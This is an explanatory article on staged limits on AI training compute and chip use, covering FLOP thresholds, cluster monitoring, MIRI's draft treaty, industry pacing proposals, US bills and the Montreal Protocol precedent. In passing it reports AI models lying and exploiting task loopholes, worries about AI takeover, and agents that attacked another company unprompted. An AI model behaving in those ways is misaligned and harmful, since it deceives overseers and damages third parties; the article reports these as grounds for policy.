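# Staged restrictions on AI training compute and hardware use

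## What a staged restriction on AI compute consists of

A staged restriction on AI compute is a set of rules that limits in stages how much computing power developers may use to train AI. It prohibits some activities from set dates, specifies what happens to existing chips and models, and requires owners and developers to report to an authority. No country had adopted one by December 2026. Governments have restricted other goods this way, including ozone-depleting chemicals under the Montreal Protocol. Researchers and legislators have proposed versions for AI, and some heads of AI companies have called for slowing AI development by other means.

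### Training, chips and compute

Training produces a working model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. A computer repeatedly runs examples from the training data through the model, measures the error and changes the weights to reduce it. Developers usually begin with one very large run, called pretraining, and follow it with post-training, which teaches the model skills such as following instructions. Inference means running a trained model, for example to answer a question or write a program, without changing its weights.

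Training and inference both run on AI chips, which are processors designed for this work or readily used in it. Their speed is usually measured against NVIDIA's H100, which can perform 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers (FP16). Training a large model takes so many operations that developers need clusters, which are groups of chips wired together to share one task. A cluster as fast as 1,000 H100s counts as 1,000 H100-equivalents. A single H100 working at half its rated speed would take about 640 years to perform 10²⁵ operations. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty on superintelligence estimates that some 30 models had passed that total by 2025. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a US research organisation that argues for an international halt.

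Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP):

> training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × share of that speed achieved × time

The third factor is below one because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al. 2025), the full text of MIRI's draft, assumes 50% when estimating what training runs cost. At 50%, 1,000 H100s running for 30 days (2.592 million seconds) yield 1,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5 × 2.592 × 10⁶, or about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Two thousand chips reach the same total in 15 days. To tell how large a model a cluster's owner has trained, an authority therefore needs to know how long the chips ran and what they were running, as well as how many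 there are.

Compute is a proxy for what a model can do, but better training methods (algorithmic progress) reduce the compute needed for a given capability. A fixed limit in FLOP therefore permits more capable models every year.

### The four instruments

A phased prohibition is a ban whose scope widens in steps. A deadline is the date on which a step takes effect or a duty falls due. Grandfathering exempts, wholly or partly, whatever existed before a cut-off date. Notification obliges someone to tell the authority a fact or a plan, and differs from a licence in that the person need not wait for permission. A simple invented rule, adopted on 1 January 2028, contains all four:

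1. From 1 January 2029 nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. From 1 January 2030 the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP.
2. From 1 January 2029 nobody may operate a cluster of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents outside a site that the authority inspects. Clusters that were in operation before 1 January 2028 are exempt until 1 January 2031.
3. Owners of more than 1,000 H100-equivalents must report their number and location by 1 July 2028. Anyone planning a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP must tell the authority 30 days before it starts.

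Suppose a company built a cluster of 20,000 H100s in 2027. It must report the cluster by July 2028. If the chips run at half their rated speed, the company can use the whole cluster to train a single model for about 117 days under the 2029 limit, but for less than 12 days under the limit that applies from 2030. For the rest of the year, the chips can run inference or train smaller models. A competitor that builds an identical cluster in the summer of 2028 faces the same training limits but must admit inspectors from January 2029, two years before the first company has to.

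For those two years, the authority depends on what the first company chooses to report. The exemption spares the owner a sudden expense but weakens supervision of clusters that were among the largest when the rule began. A designer who changes one clause has to review the others, because a longer exemption calls for stricter reporting requirements and an early deadline achieves little if the reports arrive after it.

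### Limits on hardware and limits on use

The first clause of the hypothetical rule limits use, meaning which calculations chips may perform, and the second limits hardware, meaning who may own chips, how many, and where. Hardware limits are easier to check because chips are physical objects with a sales record, whereas a cluster training a forbidden model looks much like one serving customers. But a cap on hardware alone is blunt, because it restricts inference as well as training.

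MIRI's draft restricts both training and hardware. It prohibits training above 10²⁴ FLOP and confines clusters above 16 H100-equivalents to monitored facilities, where inspectors would first establish whether the chips are doing inference or training. Scher and colleagues expect this to require people with continuing physical access to the machines until engineers develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips. The reason for regulating software through hardware is that chip production depends on a few companies. MIRI points out that NVIDIA designs most AI chips and TSMC makes them, on machines that only ASML builds.

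A limit on owning chips can leave developers free to rent computing power on them. Chinese developers who could not buy chips restricted by American export policy rented computing power on them in data centres abroad, and the Commerce Department did not issue an interim rule against this until 16 November 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

### Why people propose limits, and why others reject them

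Scher and colleagues at MIRI want to stop progress towards superintelligence, by which they mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They note that training sets the values of as many as trillions of weights, and that nobody can inspect those weights to find a model's goals or edit them to give it one. Developers already fail at easier problems than controlling a superintelligence. Users still talk models out of their safeguards, and models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie. Scher and colleagues argue that if AI systems took over AI research, they might produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years, and that a mistake with such AI would leave no chance to try again. They think licensing would not solve the problem because regulators do not know how to align such systems either. They therefore want development to halt, possibly for decades,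 until someone knows how.

The case for the restrictions depends heavily on the premise that developers will not solve alignment (making a system reliably pursue what its makers intend) in time. The paper acknowledges that it does not fully defend this premise, and its fallback argument is that even a 10% chance of extinction would be intolerable. It cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at 10% or more, on the condition that AI comes to outperform humans at every task. That is a reason for precautions that require large sacrifices, but it does not settle whether to halt development for decades or slow it down. The paper concedes that a halt would forgo useful capabilities, give up the American lead and open some paths to authoritarian abuse.

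In autumn 2026 several laboratory heads asked for the slower pace. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, without anyone asking them to. Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, thought that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, since the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He now believes that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

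Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposes that the law bar a much more capable new model from helping to build the next one for 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a period of 14 days, and Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competition. The company has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants regulators to restrict models by capability rather than computing power, blocking those that pass certain thresholds without a matching gain in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he gives no values for these thresholds.

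OpenAI's leaders took a similar position on the same day, 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The company would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Capability is closer than compute to what people fear, but it is harder to write into a prohibition. A developer can calculate the compute of a planned training run in advance, but can only forecast the model's capabilities until there is a model to test.

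The US administration rejects even the slower pace. Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, reports that President Trump's reason is that America must stay ahead of China. Trump has also called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". The worry about China is partly justified if only one country restricts training. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. The MIRI researchers conclude that the United States and China must restrict training together. The main dispute is whether they could, and Hsiao adds that Amodei concedes that a verifiable limit between the two may be out of reach. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds the objection about China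 less serious than Amodei does, because he judges the American lead to be larger and believes that the United States has other ways to slow China down.

Other critics distrust whoever would control the restrictions. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports an objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, that Amodei's plan makes the regulator a single point of failure and lets the established laboratories write rules that shut out newcomers. Trump had mocked the same proposals in September as regulation that would bankrupt the companies asking for it. The two complaints are unlikely to both be right about the same law, and which one applies will depend on where the threshold is set and who must pay for compliance. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, instead favours regulation, and for that reason does not want the head of a company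 that is winning the race to set the pace.

### Law, bills and proposals in December 2026

No US federal law limits the compute a developer may use for training. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The federal restrictions in force apply to hardware, particularly sales to foreign buyers. The Commerce Department decides which advanced chips companies may sell to China. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May the department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped.

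Some local limits on data centres also passed in the November elections. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) counts over 40 successful ballot measures, while Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, gives about 33 out of roughly 45. These measures concern data centre sites, and voters decided them mainly over electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. The European Union's AI Act is closer to a restriction on training compute, since it attaches notification and safety duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but it does not prohibit such training.

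Several bills would go further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which is in committee in both chambers, would pause training above 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department has written safety rules. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", as quoted by Crowell & Moring. Lori Trahan, a Democrat and one of the bill's two lead authors, is rewriting it to add audits of recursive self-improvement. The chip bills may advance first. House leaders of both parties have backed adding export restrictions to the annual defence act. The updated AI OVERWATCH Act, one candidate for inclusion, would permanently ban the sale of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them.

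MIRI's treaty, Amodei's principles and OpenAI's thresholds are proposals without legal force. The companies' own delays also have no legal force, and Amodei describes Anthropic's as experiments, without promising that they will last.

Republicans controlled Congress in September, when Cappelletti (2026) gave the superintelligence bill "long odds" in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Democrats have since won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Pending bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The new majorities fall short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a presidential veto.

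## Choosing what to prohibit and where to set the threshold

Training a model requires making chips, selling them, installing them in a cluster, and connecting them to power and to each other. A restriction can apply to any of these steps or to the training run itself. The choice determines who must comply and how much lawful computing the rule will hinder. A designer who restricts training runs must also choose a threshold, and published proposals differ by a factor of a thousand.

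### Five points at which a rule can apply

Only a few companies would have to comply with a rule on making chips. TSMC has around 90% of the market for the advanced processors in AI chips, according to Scher and colleagues. Most AI chips come from one generation of its manufacturing process, which probably only two or three plants support, and two or three companies dominate the high-bandwidth memory they also need. Adding the chip designers and ASML brings the total to roughly ten companies, although China is building its own supply chain. Inspectors at the plants could count AI chips and tell them from smartphone chips by their large memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices. They could not know what each chip would later compute, so a cap on production would restrict a hospital that wants to run an existing model as much as a developer training a new one. It would also not affect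 chips already sold. Scher and colleagues therefore prefer to let production continue under monitoring, possibly with an annual limit to prevent stockpiling. They see a ban as the alternative if monitoring fails.

A rule on sales covers the same manufacturers, plus server builders, distributors and anyone who resells a used chip, so nobody can fix the number of parties in advance. Invoices and serial numbers show how many chips changed hands and between whom. In MIRI's draft, every transfer of AI chips needs 14 days' notice and the approval of an international technical body, which by default approves transfers between member countries and refuses all others. The draft is stricter about the machines that make chips, because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep producing long after its host country leaves the agreement. Sales rules are good at keeping chips out of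 particular countries but poor at separating training from other uses, since buyers can change their plans once they have the chips.

An authority can first see the hardware for a large training run being assembled when owners install chips in clusters. A rule at this stage applies to the owners and operators of data centres, and the cluster size at which it begins determines how many of them must comply. Scher and colleagues think that clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably locate those of 10,000. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Their definition of a cluster covers chips in the same place, chips with links faster than 25 gigabits per second between machines, and chips that share a task over a network. A laboratory with two servers of eight H100s each would be just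 within the 16-chip limit, and a third server would put it over the limit.

Such a rule covers every supercomputer, whatever it calculates. Owners of large data centres could keep their chips where they are, but smaller owners might have to move theirs into a monitored building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Restrictions can also take effect before any chips arrive. For example, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill in March (U.S. Senate, 2026) for a moratorium on building new data centres.

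Rules on connecting and powering chips apply to the same operators, and possibly to electricity suppliers and makers of network equipment. An inspector can measure power use, heat and network traffic from outside a building, but these measurements give only clues about what the chips are calculating. Cutting the power stops all computing, including lawful inference, so Scher and colleagues reserve it for sites where other verification methods fail.

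Limiting the links between chips is more selective, because training a large model requires very fast links. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) suggests that each chip's hardware could enforce a list of the other chips it may connect to. He believes current chips already have the features needed for a first version of such controls. Scher and colleagues are more cautious. They use an estimate of two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand a capable government trying to cheat, plus further time to build them into new chips or add them to old ones. A limit on links would also obstruct scientific simulations that spread one calculation over many chips.

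The last option is to regulate the training run itself, in which case developers must comply. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The number of developers was probably far smaller, since the leading laboratories had each trained several of these models. An authority can check the FLOP that a developer declares against the number of chips and the hours they ran. Inference and small-scale training remain lawful. The rule also covers large specialised models, such as those for driving cars or supporting medical work, but the draft allows the technical body to grant exceptions for them.

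Scher and colleagues use rules on making, selling and installing chips to enforce their prohibition on large training runs, because hardware rules, though cruder, are easier to check. This makes sense if the countries with the chip factories take part. A country with none of the ten or so manufacturers can regulate chips only from the point of sale onwards, and would have to start by finding out which chips its own data centres contain.

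### Compute as a proxy for capability

Aguirre describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but they limit compute instead because tests can establish a model's capabilities only after training. By then a dangerous model may already exist, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns in a post on its thresholds that it may be impossible to contain.

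Developers also need to know in advance whether a training run would break the law. The superintelligence bill in Congress would ban systems that match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", according to Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Cappelletti reported that some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Yet a developer cannot be sure before a run whether the finished model will meet that definition. The bill's new federal department could also order dangerous systems offline or have them disabled, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. That power would help if a model trained below a compute threshold turned out to be dangerous, provided the department noticed in time.

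Scaling laws are measured relations between the compute used to train a model and its error in predicting unseen text. A laboratory can train several small models and extrapolate from their errors to predict a large model's error. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives two reasons why this does not yield a legal threshold. First, an error rate is not a capability, so someone would have to establish which error corresponds to, for example, the ability to carry out AI research. Benchmarks (standard tests) might help establish this, but making them match real work is notoriously hard. Second, scaling laws assume that training methods and data stay the same, and both are improving quickly. The institute thinks solid predictions might become possible once a halt had stopped that improvement. If so, the first threshold would have to rest on weaker evidence than any later one.

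Training compute does not capture every source of capability. Since OpenAI's o-series models, developers have obtained better answers by letting a model compute for longer at inference. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, mentions new prompting techniques as another reason dangerous systems will need less compute over time. Measuring training compute can also overstate the danger, because it does not distinguish a general-purpose model from one that only steers cars.

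A compute threshold will stop some harmless models and permit some dangerous ones. Exceptions can reduce the number of harmless models stopped. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better training methods so that fewer dangerous models are permitted, although they concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They argue that progress comes from both compute and methods, so developers could still advance through better methods if only compute were limited.

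### The thresholds in MIRI's draft

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lets anyone train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without telling an authority. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers must hand over their code, give access to their data and estimate the total compute before they start. This amounts to a licence, although the draft calls it monitoring, because American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing and either side can refuse. The run may use only methods on an approved list. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft prohibits training, with some exceptions. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, which in the draft includes any further training of a model that predates the agreement.

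The lowest threshold is high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. Models of that size had so far seemed harmless to Scher and colleagues. By supervising the runs above it, the authority would learn whether methods were still improving despite the research ban.

The prohibition threshold is slightly below the training compute of models that were near the state of the art in August 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 (about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates that a training run at the threshold would cost around a million dollars, which many companies and universities could afford.

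The post-training limit deals with models that are already public. Many developers have released the weights of models above 10²⁴ FLOP, and an authority cannot stop people from running their copies, but it can try to stop them from making large modifications. The draft's articles on definitions and training do not specify whether several post-training runs on the same model count together. If they do not, a developer could improve a model in a series of runs just under 10²² FLOP each and never need approval. A better clause would add up all the training behind a model, including that of any earlier model it derives from. Aguirre comes closer to this by capping the total compute that goes into a model's output.

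### What 16 unmonitored chips can do

The limit on clusters is meant to make the limits on training hard to break in secret. The difficulty depends on how long the largest unmonitored cluster would take to reach a training limit. At half their rated speed, 16 H100s perform 16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5, or about 7.9 × 10¹⁵, operations per second. They reach 10²² FLOP in 1.26 million seconds (about 15 days) and 10²⁴ FLOP in about four years.

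Scher and colleagues give "around one week" and two years for the same chips. They assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers (FP8) and run at about half their rated speed for that format. An H100 processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so matching those times with 16-bit numbers would require almost its full rated speed. They call the FP8 assumption realistic but optimistic. It also fits their counting rule, under which the authority counts either the operations in the format used or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer gains no extra allowance by switching to shorter numbers.

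| Threshold in MIRI's draft | 16 H100s at half speed, 16-bit numbers | 16 H100s at half speed, 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (training needs approval) | 15 days | 7 days |
| 10²³ FLOP (limit on post-training) | 146 days | 73 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (limit on all training) | 4 years | 2 years |

The cluster limit protects well against a secret run of 10²⁴ FLOP. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute points out that even two years would be unprecedentedly long for a training run. Someone might also discover the run in that time. The limit protects much less well against illegal post-training. Two and a half to five months is an ordinary length for a project, and the older models that people would modify may be more capable than anything they could lawfully train from scratch. The cluster's 1,280 gigabytes of memory would hinder work on the very largest models, but less so on medium-sized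 ones.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many, so the limit affects few consumers. However, the institute admits that an authority probably could not reliably monitor clusters of this size, and someone might also try to link several permitted clusters. Scher and colleagues still mention eight H100-equivalents as a possible revised limit, which would double the times in the table and make violations even harder to find.

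### Other proposed caps

Other authors have drawn the line elsewhere, and the same figure can have quite different effects from one text to another.

| Proposal | Duties begin at | Prohibition begins at | Further limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP (approval and monitoring) | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for post-training | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents only in monitored facilities |
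| Miotti | 10²¹ FLOP (proof of safeguards) | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on human-level AI and superintelligence at any compute |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second (reporting) | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second when running a model |
| Superintelligence bill of 2026 | – | 10²⁵ FLOP, until federal rules exist | Ban on superintelligence at any compute |

Miotti proposes the same upper limit as MIRI but would prohibit possessing and using models above it as well as developing them. The 50 to 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025 would become illegal, whereas under MIRI's draft people could keep running them. The lower threshold, 10²¹ FLOP, is also stricter. A single H100 at half speed reaches it in about 23 days, so one person with one chip could have to prove safeguards. Miotti defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers but does not explain how to convert operations on shorter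 numbers, which developers now largely use for training. A developer could therefore argue that a run in 16-bit numbers contains hardly any FLOP.

When Aguirre proposed a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP in March 2025, no model had yet been trained with that much compute. His cap can be high because its main purpose is to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and he relies on strict liability and licensing to deal with dangerous systems below that level. He accepts that unless a cap is quite low, it is unlikely to prevent AI capable of severe social disruption. MIRI does not trust regulators to recognise a safe system, so it has to rely much more on the compute limit.

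Aguirre also limits models to 10²⁰ FLOP per second to keep AI from operating too quickly. That is the full rated speed of about 100,000 H100s. A cluster running at that speed would reach his training cap in 10⁷ seconds, or 116 days. A speed limit also has the advantage of restraining some of the gains developers get from inference.

Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of the 2026 bill describes the pause without giving a figure, so anyone relying on the 10²⁵ threshold should check it against the bill's text. A 2025 bill defined advanced AI systems as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes as deliberately high. Developers of such systems would have had to join a federal programme and supply code, data and weights on request.

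The European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in SB 53 both trigger duties, so they are not directly comparable to a threshold for prohibition. A reporting threshold set ten times too low makes some companies fill in unnecessary forms, but the same error in a prohibition would bar them from building the model.

### The objection that 10²⁴ FLOP is too low

About 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, and none caused a catastrophe. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP therefore seems to prohibit models that experience has shown to be safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute accepts that too low a limit would sacrifice a lot of value. A reader of its post said that regulators in Europe and California do not consider models of this size frontier models, and expected resistance for that reason.

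The institute did not claim that the models of the time were dangerous in the relevant sense, and its reply concerns later models. (Since then, OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face, which was not a catastrophe but makes the record less reassuring.) The institute expected an agreement to take effect one or two years after it wrote, and it cites an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after two years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what had previously taken 9 × 10²⁴. The institute adds that more recent data suggest a faster trend.

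The strength of this reply depends on which models one considers safe. If models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 are safe enough, the limit for 2027 would have to be about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is almost exactly MIRI's figure. But the largest training runs by 2025 used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If those models are safe enough, the same calculation gives a limit of about 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and better methods alone do not explain why the limit should be some 50 times lower than that.

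The rest is a safety margin. Nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher. When the institute wrote, AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would substantially help novices seeking biological or chemical weapons, and there was anecdotal evidence that AI was speeding up AI development. Given this uncertainty, it makes sense to set the threshold below the largest training runs so far. It is harder to say how far below, and Scher and colleagues call their own numbers guesses. A factor of 50 will seem a small sacrifice to readers who share their belief that the first serious mistake would also be the last, but wasteful to those who expect smaller accidents to give warning first, particularly if the restriction is to last for decades.

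Higher limits are also easier to enforce. If an authority wants any unmonitored cluster to need at least four years to reach a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, it can leave clusters of up to 160 H100-equivalents unmonitored. At 10²⁶ FLOP the figure is 1,600, and at Aguirre's 10²⁷ it is 16,000, a size that intelligence services can probably already find. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute recognised that higher limits are more practical to monitor but gave this little weight, so inspectors would have to look for clusters of 17 chips. Much lower limits would be practically impossible to enforce. Another reader of the institute's post thinks that 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough for a superintelligence. A single H100 running at half speed performs that many operations in less than two and a half days, and the reader concludes that no plan should depend on preventing computations of that size.

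## Setting the stages and the dates

To enforce a lower threshold, an authority must first find smaller clusters. A staged restriction allows time for that search by starting with duties that are easy to check and adding harder ones later. Its designer must decide the order of the steps, what triggers each one, and how much danger to accept before the later ones take effect.

### Count, freeze, reduce, prohibit

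The first stage is counting, because regulators cannot freeze or halve an unknown quantity. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, originally gave each country three months after joining to report its production, imports and exports for 1986, or its best estimates (HMSO, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). The European Union lacked such figures when it began trading carbon permits in 2005, so regulators set the first caps from estimates. They issued too many permits and the price crashed, according to Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*. An authority that capped developers' compute before counting their chips could also set its caps too high.

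A freeze stops the counted quantity from growing. It places little burden on current owners, but its effect depends on which quantity the designer freezes. Suppose the world had 10 million H100-equivalents, factories added 5 million a year and each chip lasted five years. If a rule froze production at that rate, the number of working chips would still rise to 25 million before scrapping balanced new supply. Freezing the size of training runs does not hold capabilities constant, because training methods keep improving.

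The same problem affects the size of each reduction. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, as in the estimate MIRI uses, the limit must fall by two-thirds a year just to keep capabilities level. With a cut of 20% a year, which would be substantial for a pollutant, the compute allowed would still grow 2.4-fold each year after adjusting for better methods. A schedule that started at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the size of the largest training runs by 2025, and fell by two-thirds a year would take more than five and a half years to reach MIRI's 10²⁴ FLOP. Getting there in two years would require dividing the limit by about 22 each year.

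A prohibition removes the remaining allowance, usually with exceptions. An authority can prohibit the largest training runs while it is still looking for small clusters, as long as it can already find the sites where large runs are possible.

### Dates, conditions and defaults

A calendar date lets developers and chip owners plan, and it takes effect without a further decision. But whoever sets the date has to guess when inspectors, monitoring equipment and secure buildings will be ready. A condition such as "when verification works" avoids the guess, but then someone must judge whether verification works. A country that dislikes the next stage can dispute the results of verification trials or delay them. A usable condition therefore needs a measurable test and a named judge. For example, the next stage could begin once inspectors have detected nine out of ten training runs that testers tried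 to hide from them.

The agreement also has to specify what happens if its members reach no decision. The Montreal negotiators scheduled a 50% cut for July 1998 that would apply unless two-thirds of the voting countries, representing two-thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise. In MIRI's draft agreement, by contrast, Scher and colleagues give authority to an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, and a proposal fails if the two do not agree. If each new stage required such a decision, either country could block it by doing nothing. It would be safer to write the later stages and their dates into the agreement and let the council postpone them only by consensus.

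The draft handles chip factories in a third way. If the technical body cannot yet track a factory's production, the factory must stop making AI chips until the body declares the monitoring acceptable. Because acceptable monitoring ends a restriction instead of starting one, the manufacturer has a reason to help the inspectors. The same clause could apply to large clusters, which would stay off until monitoring worked. This would be expensive for the owners and would interrupt lawful inference, so it makes most sense where officials suspect that someone will deliberately delay the inspections.

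### Staging or an immediate ban

Scher and colleagues defend staging largely on political grounds. In mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to halt AI development, but both might accept less burdensome measures first. In arms control, exchanges of information have often preceded limits. Staging also gives the authority time to recruit and train inspectors, people who depend on a cluster time to move their work, and engineers time to test ways of checking what chips are doing. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left out underground tests because they were hard to detect.

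That treaty also shows the risk of relying on later stages. Underground testing continued for decades, and a comprehensive test ban, opened for signature in 1996, has still not entered into force. The first stage probably weakened pressure for the second by ending most radioactive fallout, which had caused much of the public alarm. An AI restriction could stall in the same way if registering chips and publishing safety reports reassured voters enough that nobody insisted on limits.

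The other objection is that danger grows in the meantime. Once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe or automate AI research, an authority would have to control inference as well as training, and Scher and colleagues expect controls on inference to be more invasive. Chips also spread to more owners every year, and governments that come to see AI as a strategic asset may build secret data centres. A series of announced deadlines gives states more opportunities to hide chips and companies a reason to buy them early.

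How much weight this deserves depends mainly on when one expects dangerous models. Spending two years counting chips leaves time for restrictions if those models are ten years away, but not if they are two years away. The type of harm also matters. An extra year of CFC production did limited additional damage, from which the ozone layer could recover. If the MIRI researchers are right, a single model could do irreparable damage, so restrictions delayed until after its training run could come too late.

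An authority could immediately ban training runs on the scale of 5 × 10²⁶ operations and introduce lower limits later. At half their rated speed, 100,000 H100s take about 117 days to perform that many operations on 16-bit numbers, or about 58 days on 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues consider clusters of that size hard to hide, so inspectors whom the government already has or can quickly hire could check compliance. The lower limits have to wait because they depend on finding small clusters. This order also applies the strictest rule first where the danger is probably greatest. It would not satisfy people who think 10²⁵ FLOP is already too much, but a lower limit would help them little until someone could enforce it.

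### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is the best-known case of a modest first stage leading to a prohibition. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, aerosols and foams, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. The baseline was each country's level in 1986, the year before the treaty, so no government could get a larger allowance by expanding production after signing. As a concession, countries could add the output of plants they had contracted for or begun to build before 16 September 1987, if national legislation had already provided for them by the start of that year and the plants were finished by the end of 1990.

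The Montreal Protocol set separate limits on production and consumption, and defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Countries calculated the total for each group of chemicals by multiplying the weight of each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential and adding the results. They could therefore choose which CFCs to give up first, and giving up the most harmful ones left more room under the limit.

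The treaty entered into force in January 1989, and developed countries had to freeze their CFC consumption from July of that year. The later steps changed twice, and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) gives the revised schedules in *Annex I* (1990) and *Annex I* (1992).

| CFC limit for developed countries, as a share of the 1986 level | Schedule of 1987 | Schedule of 1990 | Schedule of 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
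| 80% | July 1993 | – | – |
| 50% | July 1998 | January 1995 | – |
| 25% | – | – | January 1994 |
| 15% | – | January 1997 | – |
| 0% | – | January 2000 | January 1996 |

In 1987 the parties agreed only to halve CFCs. Five years later they agreed to stop producing them by a date two and a half years before the halving had been due. They made large changes to the schedule rather than adding small steps. The 1990 revision dropped the 80% stage, and the 1992 revision cut the limit from the full 1986 level to a quarter of it in January 1994, about 13 months after the Copenhagen meeting where it was agreed. The 1990 text had also committed the parties to a review in 1992, with the stated aim of speeding up the reductions, so countries that wanted faster cuts did not have to persuade the others to discuss them.

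These changes were possible because the treaty separates adjustments from amendments. An adjustment tightens the limits on a chemical that the treaty already covers. At least every four years, the parties assess the limits with the help of expert panels. A proposed adjustment must reach governments six months before a meeting, and if the parties cannot reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting can adopt it. In 1987, the two-thirds also had to represent at least half of total consumption, which gave the large consumers considerable power. The current text of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) instead requires the two-thirds to include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the parties receive official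 notice. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

Developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person could postpone each step by ten years. Their baseline for reductions was the lower of their 1995 to 1997 average and 0.3 kilograms per person. Because the baseline years were far in the future, a country could gain by increasing its consumption until then, and the 0.3-kilogram ceiling limited that gain. UNEP's *Annex I* (1995) confirms the ten-year delay but counts it from the 1990 schedule, so developing countries had until 2010 to stop, 14 years longer than developed ones. Meanwhile, producers in developed countries could keep making limited quantities for them.

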